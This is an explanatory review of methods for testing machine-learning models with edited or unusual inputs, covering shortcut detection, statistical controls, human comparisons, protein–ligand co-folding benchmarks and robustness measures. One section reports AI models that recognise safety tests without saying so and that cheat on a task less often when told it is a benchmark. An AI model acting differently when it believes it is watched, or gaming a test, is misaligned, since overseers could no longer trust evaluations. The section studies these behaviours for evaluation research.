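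The tester names an attribute that might be involved, such as sex, but not the visible feature that reveals it. Besides the audited model, OSCAR needs one model trained for the same task on data balanced by sex, and another trained to predict sex. It divides the images into regions and ranks the regions by their typical importance to each model. It then calculates

ρ = corr(e_audited, e_attribute)

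Each e is the part of a model's ranking that the balanced model's ranking does not explain. A high ρ means the audited model and the sex predictor tend to rank the same regions higher than we would expect from the task alone.

Achara and colleagues tried this on models trained on data with a deliberately built-in shortcut. In one set of 10,000 chest X-rays, the patient's sex predicted whether there was fluid around the lungs in all but 50 images. Across faces, X-rays and brain scans, ρ was between 0.76 and 0.97. As they added more exceptions to the training data, ρ fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces.

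They also tested whether a simple classifier could predict a patient's sex from the X-ray models' internal values. It worked almost equally well on one skewed model (AUROC 0.924) and its balanced counterpart (0.909), although the balanced model was much more accurate on its worst subgroup. Finding the information inside a model was therefore a poor guide to whether the model used it.

The correlation alone does not prove that a network uses the suspicious regions either. Stronger evidence came from reducing the influence of those regions inside one network that classified hair colour. Its accuracy on the worst combination of hair colour and gender rose from 20.8% to 74.8%. When the map of those regions was shifted to the wrong places, that accuracy averaged 21.1%. On X-rays, the improvement was small for one network and absent for another.

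OSCAR cannot find a cue unrelated to the attribute the tester chose. It also needs images that line up, so that a given region shows roughly the same thing in each, and attribution maps that reflect what the model uses. Its default maps may not meet the second requirement, because they use gradients, and *Did Models Learn Sufficiently?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes gradient-based explanations as only weakly faithful.

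OSCAR's averages can also hide a cue that matters in only some images. The 2026 follow-up therefore groups images with similar maps. In one group of faces, nine of the ten most typical images were misclassified. But when Achara and colleagues masked the regions linked to the shortcut, the accuracy gap between subgroups shrank in some cases and grew in others. Each highlighted region still needs to be tested separately for this reason.

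### Proposing cues and testing them by editing

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the whole process for text, from proposing a cue to testing whether a model uses it. Its main example is natural language inference, the sentence-pair task described earlier. The paper tests two language models, BERT and RoBERTa.

First, a larger language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns that should not determine the answer. It writes each pattern, such as "the second sentence contains 'never'", as a short program that returns true or false. Another language model checks that the programs work, and duplicates are merged.

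The next step is to look for patterns associated with a label. In this data set, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when "never" appears. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that an association this strong would arise by chance, with a correction for the number of patterns tested. A pattern must pass the test on one part of the data and again on another.

So far, the procedure has examined only the data. To screen the model, it selects examples in which the cue is present but the label disagrees, such as pairs that contain "never" but are not contradictions. These are cue conflicts that already exist in the data. If the model relies on "never", it should wrongly answer "contradiction" more often here than on control examples without the word. A two-proportion test compares the rates:

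z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples, and p is the rate in both groups combined. Suppose the model answers "contradiction" for 12 of 100 conflicting examples and 50 of 1,000 controls. Then z is about 2.9, and a difference this large would arise by chance about twice in 1,000 tests.

Pairs with "never" may still differ from the others in some further way, so the last step edits them to make counterfactual pairs. GPT-4o rewrites each example to remove the cue without changing the correct label. The pattern's own program confirms that the cue is gone, and a different language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again. The effect of the edit is

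Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

where "label" is the answer associated with the cue. Ravuru and Srivastava count a cue as used if removing it lowers this probability by a statistically significant amount, and by more than a small minimum.

### What UNMASK found and what it misses

For natural language inference, ten patterns passed the data stage. They included several forms of word overlap between the two sentences, which is associated with the label "implies", and negation, which is associated with "contradicts". Editing confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa, with the same result in three training runs of each model. The pattern that pairs "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second had odds ten times as high as normal, but editing did not confirm it for either model.

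Independent evidence comes from HANS, a test set in which word overlap often suggests the wrong answer. Retraining BERT to rely less on the confirmed cues raised its accuracy on HANS by 12.58 points, to about 65%.

The method confirmed no cues in BERT models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. The data stage had selected ten words for each of two collections, but only 13 of the 20 appeared often enough to test, and removing them barely changed the predictions. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because words that express an opinion are legitimate evidence in this task. The models may still use such words. An edit has to preserve the review's opinion, so other words can still convey it.

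The quality of the edits limits the conclusions. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 preserved the correct label. If the other six changed it and the model responded correctly, they alone could lower the average probability by up to six percentage points, twice the minimum effect of three points. A cue confirmed by a small effect therefore needs a check by hand. An edit can also change a sentence's style or length along with the cue. When several cues occur in one example, the procedure normally removes them together, so Δp may overstate the effect of each.

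UNMASK also misses any cue that the first language model does not propose or that a short program cannot detect. It is easy to write a program that counts words or finds particular phrases, but harder to write one that detects a topic or a writing style.

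## Ruling out other explanations of a failure

A model can fail after a tester edits a suspected cue even if it doesn't rely on that cue. The model may have been unable to do the task before the edit, the edit may have degraded the image, or the answer key may be wrong. The tester can check for each of these, usually with less work than it took to build the inputs.

### Whether the model can do the task

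Running the model on the unaltered inputs keeps testers from mistaking an inability to do the task for reliance on a wrong cue. RoseTTAFold All-Atom, for example, misplaced the inhibitor even in unmutated MEK1, so its errors on the mutated versions don't show how it responds to the mutations. Also, if a model scores near chance on the unaltered inputs, its score can't fall much further on the altered ones.

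Some testers go further and keep only the inputs that the model got right. This creates a new problem if the model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly every time it sees them, and it gets about 180 right. If the tester asks those 180 again unchanged, the model gets only about 162 right. If the tester had edited the questions in between, the loss of 18 would have looked like an effect of the edit.

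### Whether the edit reached the model

An edit can be lost before it reaches the network, as when an unchanged alignment hides a mutation in a protein. Ordinary screens and image files represent each colour value as one of 256 levels, so rounding undoes any edit that moves a value by less than half a level. Firestone notes in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020) that some adversarial perturbations are this small. People who fail to notice such a perturbation on a screen have seen only the original picture.

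Even large edits can disappear before the network receives them. A program may shrink a photograph until an extra leg is a smudge, or sample only a few frames of a video and skip the impossible moment. The tester should therefore save each input exactly as the network receives it, after any resizing, cropping or sampling, and compare the edited and unedited versions to check that the edit is still there.

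This check matters most when a model fails by giving the same answer as before. If a model still answers "four" after a dog gains a fifth leg, the tester can replace the dog with a duck. If the answer changes to "two", the picture is reaching the model and affecting its count.

### A control that changes the input as much

When a model fails by changing its answer, the tester needs a control input that is changed about as much as the test input but keeps the cue under test intact. Suppose a tester cuts a cow out of a pasture and pastes it onto sand. The cutting leaves a seam around the cow, and the light on it no longer matches the scene. Pasting the same cow onto a different pasture produces a similar seam and lighting mismatch but keeps the cow on grass. If accuracy falls just as far, the pasting probably caused the drop, not the sand.

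The tester can isolate the effect of the seam by cutting out the cow and pasting it back in the same place. Repeating the test with another editing method also helps, because different tools leave different traces. The failures in VLMBias, for instance, also appeared in pictures drawn with code instead of an image generator.

It is often unclear what counts as an equal change. Brightening the whole sky alters far more pixels than erasing a cow's head but does much less to hide the cow. A tester could replace equal numbers of residues in a protein's pocket and on its far side, but the far residues may matter less to the protein's shape. Because no measure is obviously right, it is safer to run several controls and compare the cue change with the most damaging control.

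### A worked example

A tester has 200 photographs and makes two edited versions of each, one with a control change and one with the cue changed.

| Version | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 180 | 90% |
| Control change | 170 | 85% |
| Cue change | 120 | 60% |

The cue change costs the model 60 right answers, but the control change alone costs 10. The cue effect is therefore

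60 − 10 = 50 photographs, or 25 percentage points

Without the control, the tester would have reported 30 points.

To find out whether chance could explain this, the tester compares the two edited versions of each photograph:

| | Right after cue change | Wrong after cue change |
|---|---|---|
| Right after control change | 114 | 56 |
| Wrong after control change | 6 | 24 |

McNemar's test uses only the 62 photographs for which the outcomes differ. If the cue change did no more harm than the control, these should split about evenly, 31 to 31. The statistic measures how far the real split is from even:

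(56 − 6)² / (56 + 6) = 2,500 / 62 = 40.3

A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, and a value of 40.3 less than once in a billion. The size of the effect is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18 to 32 points.

The tester can conclude that the cue change lowers this model's accuracy on photographs like these much more than the control change does. The tester can attribute the difference to the cue only if the two edits do about the same damage in other respects, which the statistic doesn't measure. To say that the model follows the wrong cue, the tester has to check, as in any cue-conflict test, whether the model now labels most of the 56 photographs in the upper right cell "camel".

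The effect also doesn't measure the share of photographs on which the model uses the cue. A model that can use the animal when the background doesn't help might still use the background for nearly every ordinary photograph and lose only 25 points.

### Repeated runs and rewordings

Many language models choose their words partly at random, so a single run can make a harmless edit look damaging. Running every version several times shows how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. Rewording the question helps show whether a phrase in it, rather than the picture, caused the failure. VLMBias, for example, asked each question in two neutral wordings.

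Repeated answers are not new items, however. If the tester ran all 200 photographs five times, got identical results and entered every answer separately, the statistic would become

(280 − 30)² / (280 + 30) = 201.6

Running each photograph five times gives five times as many results, but the tester learns nothing about any other photograph. It is better to combine the five runs into one result per photograph first, for example by taking the most common answer. Results from ten crops of the same cow need to be combined in the same way.

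Repeating the runs on one trained model also doesn't show how other models trained the same way would behave. The robot variant that followed the camera view in 45% of crossed trials varied so much between training runs that a developer would have to retrain it several times before blaming the architecture or the training data.

### Invalid inputs from automatic generators

All of this depends on having the correct label for the edited input. Programs that generate test inputs usually start from an image with a known label, change it until the classifier gives a different label, and report a failure. They still use the original label as the correct answer for the changed image.

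Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, tested this assumption on five generators. They ran the generators on handwritten digits, photographs of house numbers and everyday photographs, and had 220 people judge the results. An input counted as valid if a person could confidently give it a label from the task, even if it looked unrealistic or physically impossible.

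They also tried two automatic validators. Each uses a network trained to compress the classifier's training images and then rebuild them. Such a network rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so the validator rejects an image when the rebuilt copy differs too much from the original. The validators accepted 84% of the generated images and agreed with people 78% of the time. These figures are averages, and the individual results vary widely, as those for house numbers show. All the images in the table began as pictures of the digit 5.

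| Generator | What it changes | Valid, automatic validator (SelfOracle) | Valid, people | Valid images that kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | Pixels | 99% | 77% | 79% |
| DLFuzz | Pixels | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| Sinvad | The compressed code from which a network draws the image | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| Feature Perturbations | Early layers of an image-generating network | 100% | 81% | 46% |
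| DeepJanus | The digit's outline | 1% | 61% | 9% |

Most of Sinvad's images looked like proper house numbers, but they usually no longer showed a 5. 90% were valid and 9% of those kept their label, so only about 8 in 100 of the failures it reported were real mistakes by the classifier. In the others, the classifier may well have read the new digit correctly. On average, only 38% of the valid house-number images kept their label.

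These percentages are approximate. Two people judged each image, and Riccio and Tonella left out those the two judges disagreed on, roughly a quarter of the house numbers. The house-number photographs are also small and blurred, so a slight change can turn one digit into another. Among the everyday photographs, which all started as pictures of pizzas, at least 83% of the valid images kept their label, though each generator produced only 20 of them.

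Validators like SelfOracle measure how closely an input resembles the training data, so they can reject valid inputs that are unusual by design. DeepJanus produced black-and-white digits unlike any photograph in the training data, and SelfOracle rejected 99 of 100, although people could still read many of them. Validators can also accept invalid inputs. Both validators accepted all of Sinvad's pizza images, but among the images on which the human judges agreed, they judged 40% to show no real object. A tester who builds unusual inputs therefore needs people to check at least a random sample, both for validity and for the correct label.

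### Comparing the model with people

Human scores help show that the edited inputs are clear enough to answer. Testers also use them to argue that a model works differently from a person, and that argument depends heavily on the test conditions. Firestone borrows psychology's distinction between competence, which is what a system knows or can do, and performance, which is what it does under particular conditions.

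Babies stare longer at a floating object in violation-of-expectation tests, so when they drop their toys as if they did not expect them to fall, they probably just lack the motor control to act on what they expect. A fairer test can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees raised among people do not learn to speak, perhaps because of their vocal tracts, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some signs and short phrases but never learned the grammar.

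In their study of rotated objects, Ollikka and colleagues showed 24 people pictures for 40 or 150 milliseconds each. Half a second of flickering noise followed each picture, and then the person chose between two names. The same people later saw the same pictures without a time limit.

| Viewer | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 ms | 98.0% | 88.4% |
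| People, 40 ms | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |

With only 40 milliseconds to view each picture, people did about as badly as the classifiers. A tester who compared the classifiers only with unhurried people might conclude that recognizing the rotated views takes an ability networks lack, when part of the difference may be due to processing time. The comparison between 40 and 150 milliseconds is the cleanest evidence that time matters, because in the trials without a time limit, the names also appeared with the picture, no noise followed, and people had already seen each picture once.

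The errors that Ollikka and colleagues found are unlikely to come from the artificial look of the objects, which were computer drawings, even though the classifiers had trained on photographs. When the researchers rotated the objects by only 10° as a control, the five classifiers scored between 91.1% and 100%.

Equal scores do not show that people and networks use the same cues. To compare their mistakes, the researchers calculated

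κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two viewers agree on a picture if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of pictures, and κ will be about 0. If they agree on 79%, κ is 0.5. The networks' errors matched one another significantly better than they matched the errors of people who had 40 milliseconds to look. For instance, all the networks mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, while most people got it right. People had more trouble with a jellyfish, whose outline resembles a lampshade.

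Using EfficientNet to select the pictures probably exaggerates this contrast. The wrong name offered was also usually EfficientNet's own mistaken or second-best guess, so networks in particular were likely to choose it.

Adversarial images can mislead people too. Firestone describes an experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, who attacked networks that received each picture through a model of the human retina. To make these networks label a cat as a dog, the attack had to add features that look doglike to people, and people who saw the result briefly tended to call it a dog. The perturbation was visible, and Firestone does not expect differences in eyesight to explain every attack. But the result shows that a network's error can come from a cue that people can use. A tester who relies on people for the correct label should give them as long as they want to look at each image.

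The available answers also affect how strange a failure looks. Zhou and Firestone showed people some of the meaningless patterns that networks confidently label as objects, including one labelled "crossword puzzle", and made them choose from a few of the network's labels. People chose the same label as the network more often than chance would predict, though nobody would call the pattern a crossword puzzle unprompted. The network's answer therefore seems strange partly because the network has no "none of these" option.

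Some differences between people and networks remain after a fair comparison. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks to judge relations between simple shapes. The networks learned to tell whether one shape was inside another or touching it, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, which people find trivial. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and sharper eyesight did not explain the gap. This is good evidence of a real limit in those networks, though newer designs may not share it.

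Testers can also score a machine against an inflated idea of what people can do, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". For example, the majority votes in CounterCount probably set a higher standard than one person working alone would.

### Models that recognise a test

Unusual inputs can also be poor tests of current language models, because a model may infer from an unrealistic scenario that someone is testing it. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that its scenario was probably fictional. If a model acts differently when it thinks it is being tested, the result is weaker evidence of how it will act in ordinary use.

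A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The UK AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its 2026 release. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, by the think tank IAPS, the model correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed that it knew in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified tests 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions. A transcript in which the model never mentions a test is weak evidence that it took the scenario as real.

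Developers can also look in a model's internal values for signs that it recognizes a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which a judge connected such signs to a specific choice the model made in 43% of transcripts. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. But as cheema points out, Anthropic gives little indication of how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done, so a reader cannot tell whether the audit made the model look better or worse than it is.

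A model can fail a safety test because it misunderstands what the tester wants. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how six models at OpenAI, working as agents, handle a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six succeeded less often in safety tests than in comparable real use, and the gap was largest for the models that most often voiced a wrong idea of the test's purpose. Stating that the task was a test made no significant difference, but stating its correct purpose and stating a wrong one moved the success rate substantially in opposite directions.

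A model might likewise take a dog's fifth leg in an impossible picture for a drawing error and give the number of legs the artist presumably intended. This is unlikely to be the main explanation for the failures on CounterCount, because warning the models about altered pictures helped little.

A tester can treat a model's recognition of a test as another possible cue and measure its effect with paired inputs. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment of this kind, using a task that offers an easy way to cheat. One version of the prompt began with an added sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it, while Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The sentence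 also hints at what the benchmark measures, which may be why it affected Fable 5.2 when a plain statement had no effect on OpenAI's models.

Testers can also make the test harder for the model to recognise. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* starts from real conversations with identifying details removed. That works for ordinary requests, but a tester cannot make a five-legged dog or an impossible engineering problem look like everyday material without removing the feature under test.

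## Whether these tests predict failure in real use

A failure on an impossible input is evidence about the rule a model follows, but that rule may still give the right answer for most real inputs. A model can also pass these tests and still fail in real use. Pangu-Weather, for example, responded correctly to artificial disturbances but underpredicted record extremes. Protein–ligand models offer the best chance to compare test results with real performance, because researchers have tested them both on disabled binding sites and on real complexes with measured structures.

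The models often left a ligand in a pocket that could no longer hold it. If they do this because they place ligands where similar proteins usually hold them, they should do well on new ligands that bind in a familiar pocket but badly on ligands that bind elsewhere. They should also give little warning when a molecule does not bind at all, and miss changes in shape caused by mutations.

### New ligands in a familiar pocket

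Kim, Correy and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, tested predictions for Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. While looking for antiviral drugs, they had determined crystal structures of Mac1 with 551 ligands but had not yet published the structures. For 489 of the ligands, the data were good enough to judge a predicted position.

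| Method | Ligand within 2 Å (RMSD) | Centre of ligand within 2.5 Å |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | about 70% | 92% |
| Chai-1 | about 70% | 90% |
| Boltz-2 | 53% | 91% |
| DOCK3.7 (physics-based docking) | 40% | 80% |

The co-folding models' accuracy was not meaningfully related to how closely a ligand's chemical structure resembled those in the training data. AlphaFold 3 placed some of the ligands least similar to the training data to within 1 Å. Failing the disabled-pocket test therefore does not mean a model will fail on new ligands.

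However, the Mac1 result does not show that the models compute the physics of binding. Structures of Mac1 with up to 326 of the team's earlier molecules were public before the training cutoffs. All the test ligands bind in the same site, and most belong to four chemical families, so a model could do well by reusing known positions. Reuse is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Boltz-2 did worse than the other two co-folding models even though it had the latest cutoff, and so potentially the most Mac1 structures to learn from.

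In 19 of the crystal structures, part of Mac1's backbone is twisted, and in 20 a loop has swung open by about 8 Å. AlphaFold 3 predicted four of the twisted shapes and none of the open ones, and it predicted a twist in eight cases where there was none. Contacts between neighbouring proteins in the crystal may partly cause these shapes, so the errors may not be due entirely to the model. But it often placed the ligand correctly even when it got the protein's shape wrong. In their replies to referees, published with the preprint *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1-ligand complexes*, the researchers call their interpretation of this "somewhat unsettling". They suggest, much as the tests with disabled pockets did, that the models may rely on a few familiar contacts, such as those of a ring system that many of the ligands share, without modelling the physics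 of the whole complex.

### Distance from the training data

Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, reached a less favourable result with a much wider range of proteins. Their benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 complexes released after the training cutoff of the four models they compared, which include AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. They compared each complex with the training data using

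similarity = pocket overlap × ligand overlap

The first factor measures how much of the pocket a training complex shares, and the second measures how much the two bound ligands fill the same space with the same chemical features. A training complex therefore counts as similar only if both its pocket and its ligand's position are similar.

All four models became less accurate as similarity fell, and Walters describes the decline as almost linear. To check whether the unfamiliar complexes were simply harder, Škrinjar and colleagues removed each ligand from its experimental structure and had a physics-based program dock it again. Its success rate was roughly the same at every level of similarity. This control is idealised because the program started from a protein already in the right shape, but it suggests that the physics of the unfamiliar complexes is not unusually difficult.

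They also tried copying the ligand's position from the most similar training complex and adjusting it slightly. For familiar complexes, this crude method did nearly as well as AlphaFold 3. Most complexes in the usual tests are familiar. In PoseBusters, the standard set on which AlphaFold 3 easily beat earlier methods, 87% of complexes score above 50 out of 100 for similarity to training complexes.

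The two studies probably reach different conclusions about similarity because they measure it differently. Kim and colleagues compared the ligands' chemical structures, whereas Škrinjar and colleagues compared their positions in the pocket. Ligands with quite different structures can sit in a pocket in much the same way. The training data already contained many ligands in the Mac1 pocket, so few of the test ligands may have been in unfamiliar positions.

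A comparison with simple copying would help interpret the 70% success rate on Mac1. *Evaluation of Physics-Based Pose Prediction and the Role of Receptor Flexibility* describes such a comparison for another viral protein, Mpro. In a blind challenge, several co-folding entries placed over 80% of ligands correctly. A baseline that only fitted each new ligand to the known positions of earlier ones reached about 70%. The co-folding models therefore beat copying by much less than one would guess from their scores alone.

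### Ligands that bind elsewhere or not at all

*On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* (Zhang, Friesner and colleagues, 2026) tested Boltz-1x, a version of Boltz-1 that corrects physically impossible structures as it generates them. The test used 253 complexes of G-protein-coupled receptors (GPCRs), which carry signals across the cell membrane and are the targets of many drugs. None of the receptor families tested had a published structure before the training cutoff, but the training data included hundreds of GPCRs with the same overall fold.

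The model accurately predicted the part of the receptor inside the membrane, with an average error of 1.44 Å, but its median error for the ligand was 3.45 Å. It placed 114 ligands (45%) within 2.5 Å, although the paper also gives a success rate of 37%. Another 84 ligands were in roughly the right place but not positioned correctly, and the centres of the other 55 were more than 5 Å away.

Some of the worst errors involved allosteric ligands, which bind away from the receptor's main pocket. Boltz-1x often put them in the main pocket. Walters found the same with Boltz-1 on 16 proteins, each with one known ligand in the main pocket and another elsewhere. Boltz-1 placed most of the main-pocket ligands within 2.5 Å of their true positions but missed most of the others by more than 10 Å, even though the structures of both were probably in its training data. On these real inputs, the models' tendency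 to use the most familiar site leads to the wrong answer, as the tests with disabled pockets suggested it would.

The confidence scores were more useful here than on the disabled pockets. Boltz-1x reports ipTM, a score from 0 to 1 for its confidence in the ligand's position relative to the protein. The score was always below 0.80 when the model put an allosteric ligand in the main pocket. When the score was above 0.95, more than 75% of the predicted positions were correct. Confidence scores may therefore be less misleading on real complexes than they were on artificial ones.

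Drug developers also need to recognise molecules that do not bind at all. Kim and colleagues took 2,340 molecules that earlier teams had selected with a docking program and tested in the laboratory. They checked whether each method's score ranked the true binders above the rest. The table gives each method's AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Target | Binders / molecules tested | AlphaFold 3 confidence | Boltz-2 predicted affinity | DOCK3.7 score |
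|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ2 receptor | 201 / 506 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 247 / 1,293 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 205 / 541 | 0.46 | about 0.71 | about 0.71 |

AlphaFold 3 was nearly as confident about molecules that don't bind as about those that do. On the σ2 receptor, its median confidence was 74.1 for non-binders and 75.9 for binders. This resembles the disabled-pocket result, but the score is meant to estimate the accuracy of a position, not to predict binding. Boltz-2's separate component for predicting binding strength did much better. The comparison may favour DOCK3.7 because docking had selected the molecules, although the earlier teams had deliberately included some with poor docking scores.

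### Mutants with measured structures

Nobody had measured the structures of the artificially mutated proteins, so the tests could not show how wrong the predictions were. In *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure*, published in September 2026, Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern used real mutants with known structures. They collected 6,967 pairs, each made up of a natural (wild-type) protein and a version with one residue changed.

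Two crystal structures of the same protein always differ slightly, so the researchers required at least five structures of each wild-type protein. Around each residue, they measured how much the distances to its neighbours changed from one structure to another:

D = √[(1/N) Σⱼ (dⱼ − dⱼ′)²]

Here N is the number of neighbours, and dⱼ and dⱼ′ are the distances to neighbour j in the two structures. They then divided the average difference between mutant and wild type by the average difference among the wild-type structures:

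relative deformation = D(mutant, wild type) / D(wild type, wild type)

If wild-type structures typically differ from one another by 0.2 Å near a residue and the mutant differs from them by 0.8 Å, the relative deformation is 4. A model that ignores the mutation and predicts another ordinary wild-type structure would give about 1.

Across all the pairs, the deformation that AlphaFold 3 predicted at the mutated residue correlated with the measured deformation at about 0.55 (on a logarithmic scale). For mutations whose effect exceeded the usual variation by more than five standard deviations, the correlation was only about 0.2. In the paper's detailed example, the real structure changes considerably near the mutation, but the predicted structure stays close to the wild type.

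Correlations often shrink when an analysis covers only part of the range, so some of this drop could be a statistical effect. But the researchers also compared the measured deformation with the change in how much of the protein's surface is exposed to water. That correlation stayed at about 0.6 for the large deformations, so the narrower range is probably not the main explanation. The change in exposure cannot replace AlphaFold 3 as a predictor, because calculating it requires the mutant's structure.

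The main result includes mutants that may have been in the training data. For 181 mutants that were not, the correlation was even lower and became negative for the largest deformations, though the small sample makes these estimates imprecise. Considering only predictions with a confidence of at least 90 did not improve the correlation, and Boltz-2 gave similar results.

This supports the claim that AlphaFold 3's predictions change too little when a mutation really alters the structure, which was the part of the artificial-mutation results that most needed support. It also helps explain why the fault is easy to miss, since most single mutations have little effect and a prediction close to the wild type is usually right. But the study covers single mutations and the shape of the protein, not heavily mutated proteins or the position of a ligand.

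### Choosing between models with equal scores

A stress test, which uses inputs designed to probe a particular behaviour, can be useful even if it does not predict how often a model fails in practice. D'Amour and colleagues argue that if training can produce many models with equal held-out scores, a developer who checks only those scores chooses among them arbitrarily. A stress test gives the developer a reason to choose one over another.

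They trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed. They then tested the copies on ImageNet photographs with the strongest level of artificial damage and on ObjectNet, a collection of real photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation among the 50 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
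| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

If the pixelation scores follow a normal distribution, the best and worst of the 50 copies would typically differ by about 11 points. A developer who expects pixelated images could gain a lot by choosing the right copy. On ObjectNet, the same calculation gives a difference of only about one point, so the choice would hardly matter.

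D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between the copies' scores on different kinds of damage, or between those scores and ordinary accuracy, so a copy that does well on one stress test may not do well on another. The stress test therefore has to resemble the conditions the developer expects. The highest of 50 scores is also partly due to luck, so the developer should check the chosen copy on new images.

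Medical models showed the same problem in more realistic tests. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies' scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test, which the smaller number of photographs does not easily explain (p = 0.007). A clinic with that camera would have good reason to test several copies on its own photographs before choosing one. The evidence for a skin-disease model was weaker. The accuracy of its ten copies varied more than expected for one skin type (p = 0.03), but the researchers checked four types and call the result exploratory.

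### From artificial damage to natural change

For several years, researchers often measured robustness by adding noise, blur or simulated weather to ordinary photographs. They hoped that models that handled this damage would also handle natural shifts, such as photographs from a new source. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 204 models in 213 test conditions.

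Because better models tend to do better on shifted data too, they measured how far each model was above or below the usual trend:

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − β(accuracy on ordinary data)

Here β is the shifted accuracy that standard models with the same ordinary accuracy usually reach. Suppose standard models that score 80% on ordinary photographs usually score 70% on shifted ones, and those that score 90% usually score 80%. A model that scores 80% on ordinary photographs and 75% on shifted ones then has an effective robustness of +5 points. A model that scores 90% and 76% has −4, even though its shifted accuracy is higher.

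Taori and colleagues compared models' effective robustness on a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set with their robustness to artificial changes. The correlation was 0.24 for image damage and −0.05 for adversarial attacks. Effective robustness varied little on that data set, so there was little to predict, but other natural shifts led to similar conclusions. Training on much larger and more varied data helped most, but it did not always work.

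Video was an exception, as models hardened against small adversarial changes gave more consistent answers for neighbouring frames, which also differ only slightly. Their average effective robustness was 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. But hardening reduced their general accuracy, so on average the hardened ResNet-50 models still got fewer of the difficult frames right than unhardened ones.

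Some kinds of artificial damage, however, such as blur and changes in brightness, predicted natural robustness better than others. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) likewise found that some selections of artificial damage are much more predictive than others. Testers should therefore check that an average over many kinds of damage predicts performance on the natural shift they care about before relying on it.

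### When developers train on the test

Once developers train a model on a test's inputs, a higher score no longer shows whether they have fixed the underlying fault. The model may have learned a better rule, or only the right responses to those inputs and similar ones. In the school-bus study, for example, retraining AlexNet on unusual poses helped little with objects left out of the retraining.

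Co-folding models show a similar pattern. When Zhang and colleagues repeated their GPCR test with Boltz-2, it placed ligands more accurately than Boltz-1x, but 73 of the 253 complexes were now in the training data. Most of the improvement came from those 73, and the difference between the models on the other 180 was not statistically significant. Škrinjar and colleagues found that with Boltz-2's additional training data, over 25,000 archive entries, more of the test complexes resembled the training data, but the additions did not seem to improve predictions for the rest.

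Training a model on the same kind of image damage that a test uses can also make the test a worse predictor of performance in real use. Taori and colleagues found that models trained on blurred or brightened photographs were not substantially more robust to new data sets, even though scores on such photographs were among the better predictors of natural robustness. A high score may reflect a broader strength that also helps on natural photographs when the model has not had this training, but could result only from training on blur when it has.

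A test can lose its value even if nobody trains on it, particularly if its makers chose the inputs because one model failed on them. Such a test may mostly measure the weaknesses of one generation of models. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs scored close to chance on it. Among more accurate models, each additional point on ordinary photographs came with at least eight more points on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues describe a similar case in language with Swag, a test of everyday reasoning built in the same way. When Swag appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

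Keeping the answers private helps only until they are released. Kim and colleagues withheld their Mac1 structures during peer review so that no new model could train on them, and planned to release them with the paper, which appeared in October 2026. The structures are still a fair test for models with training cutoffs before that date, but later models may have trained on them.

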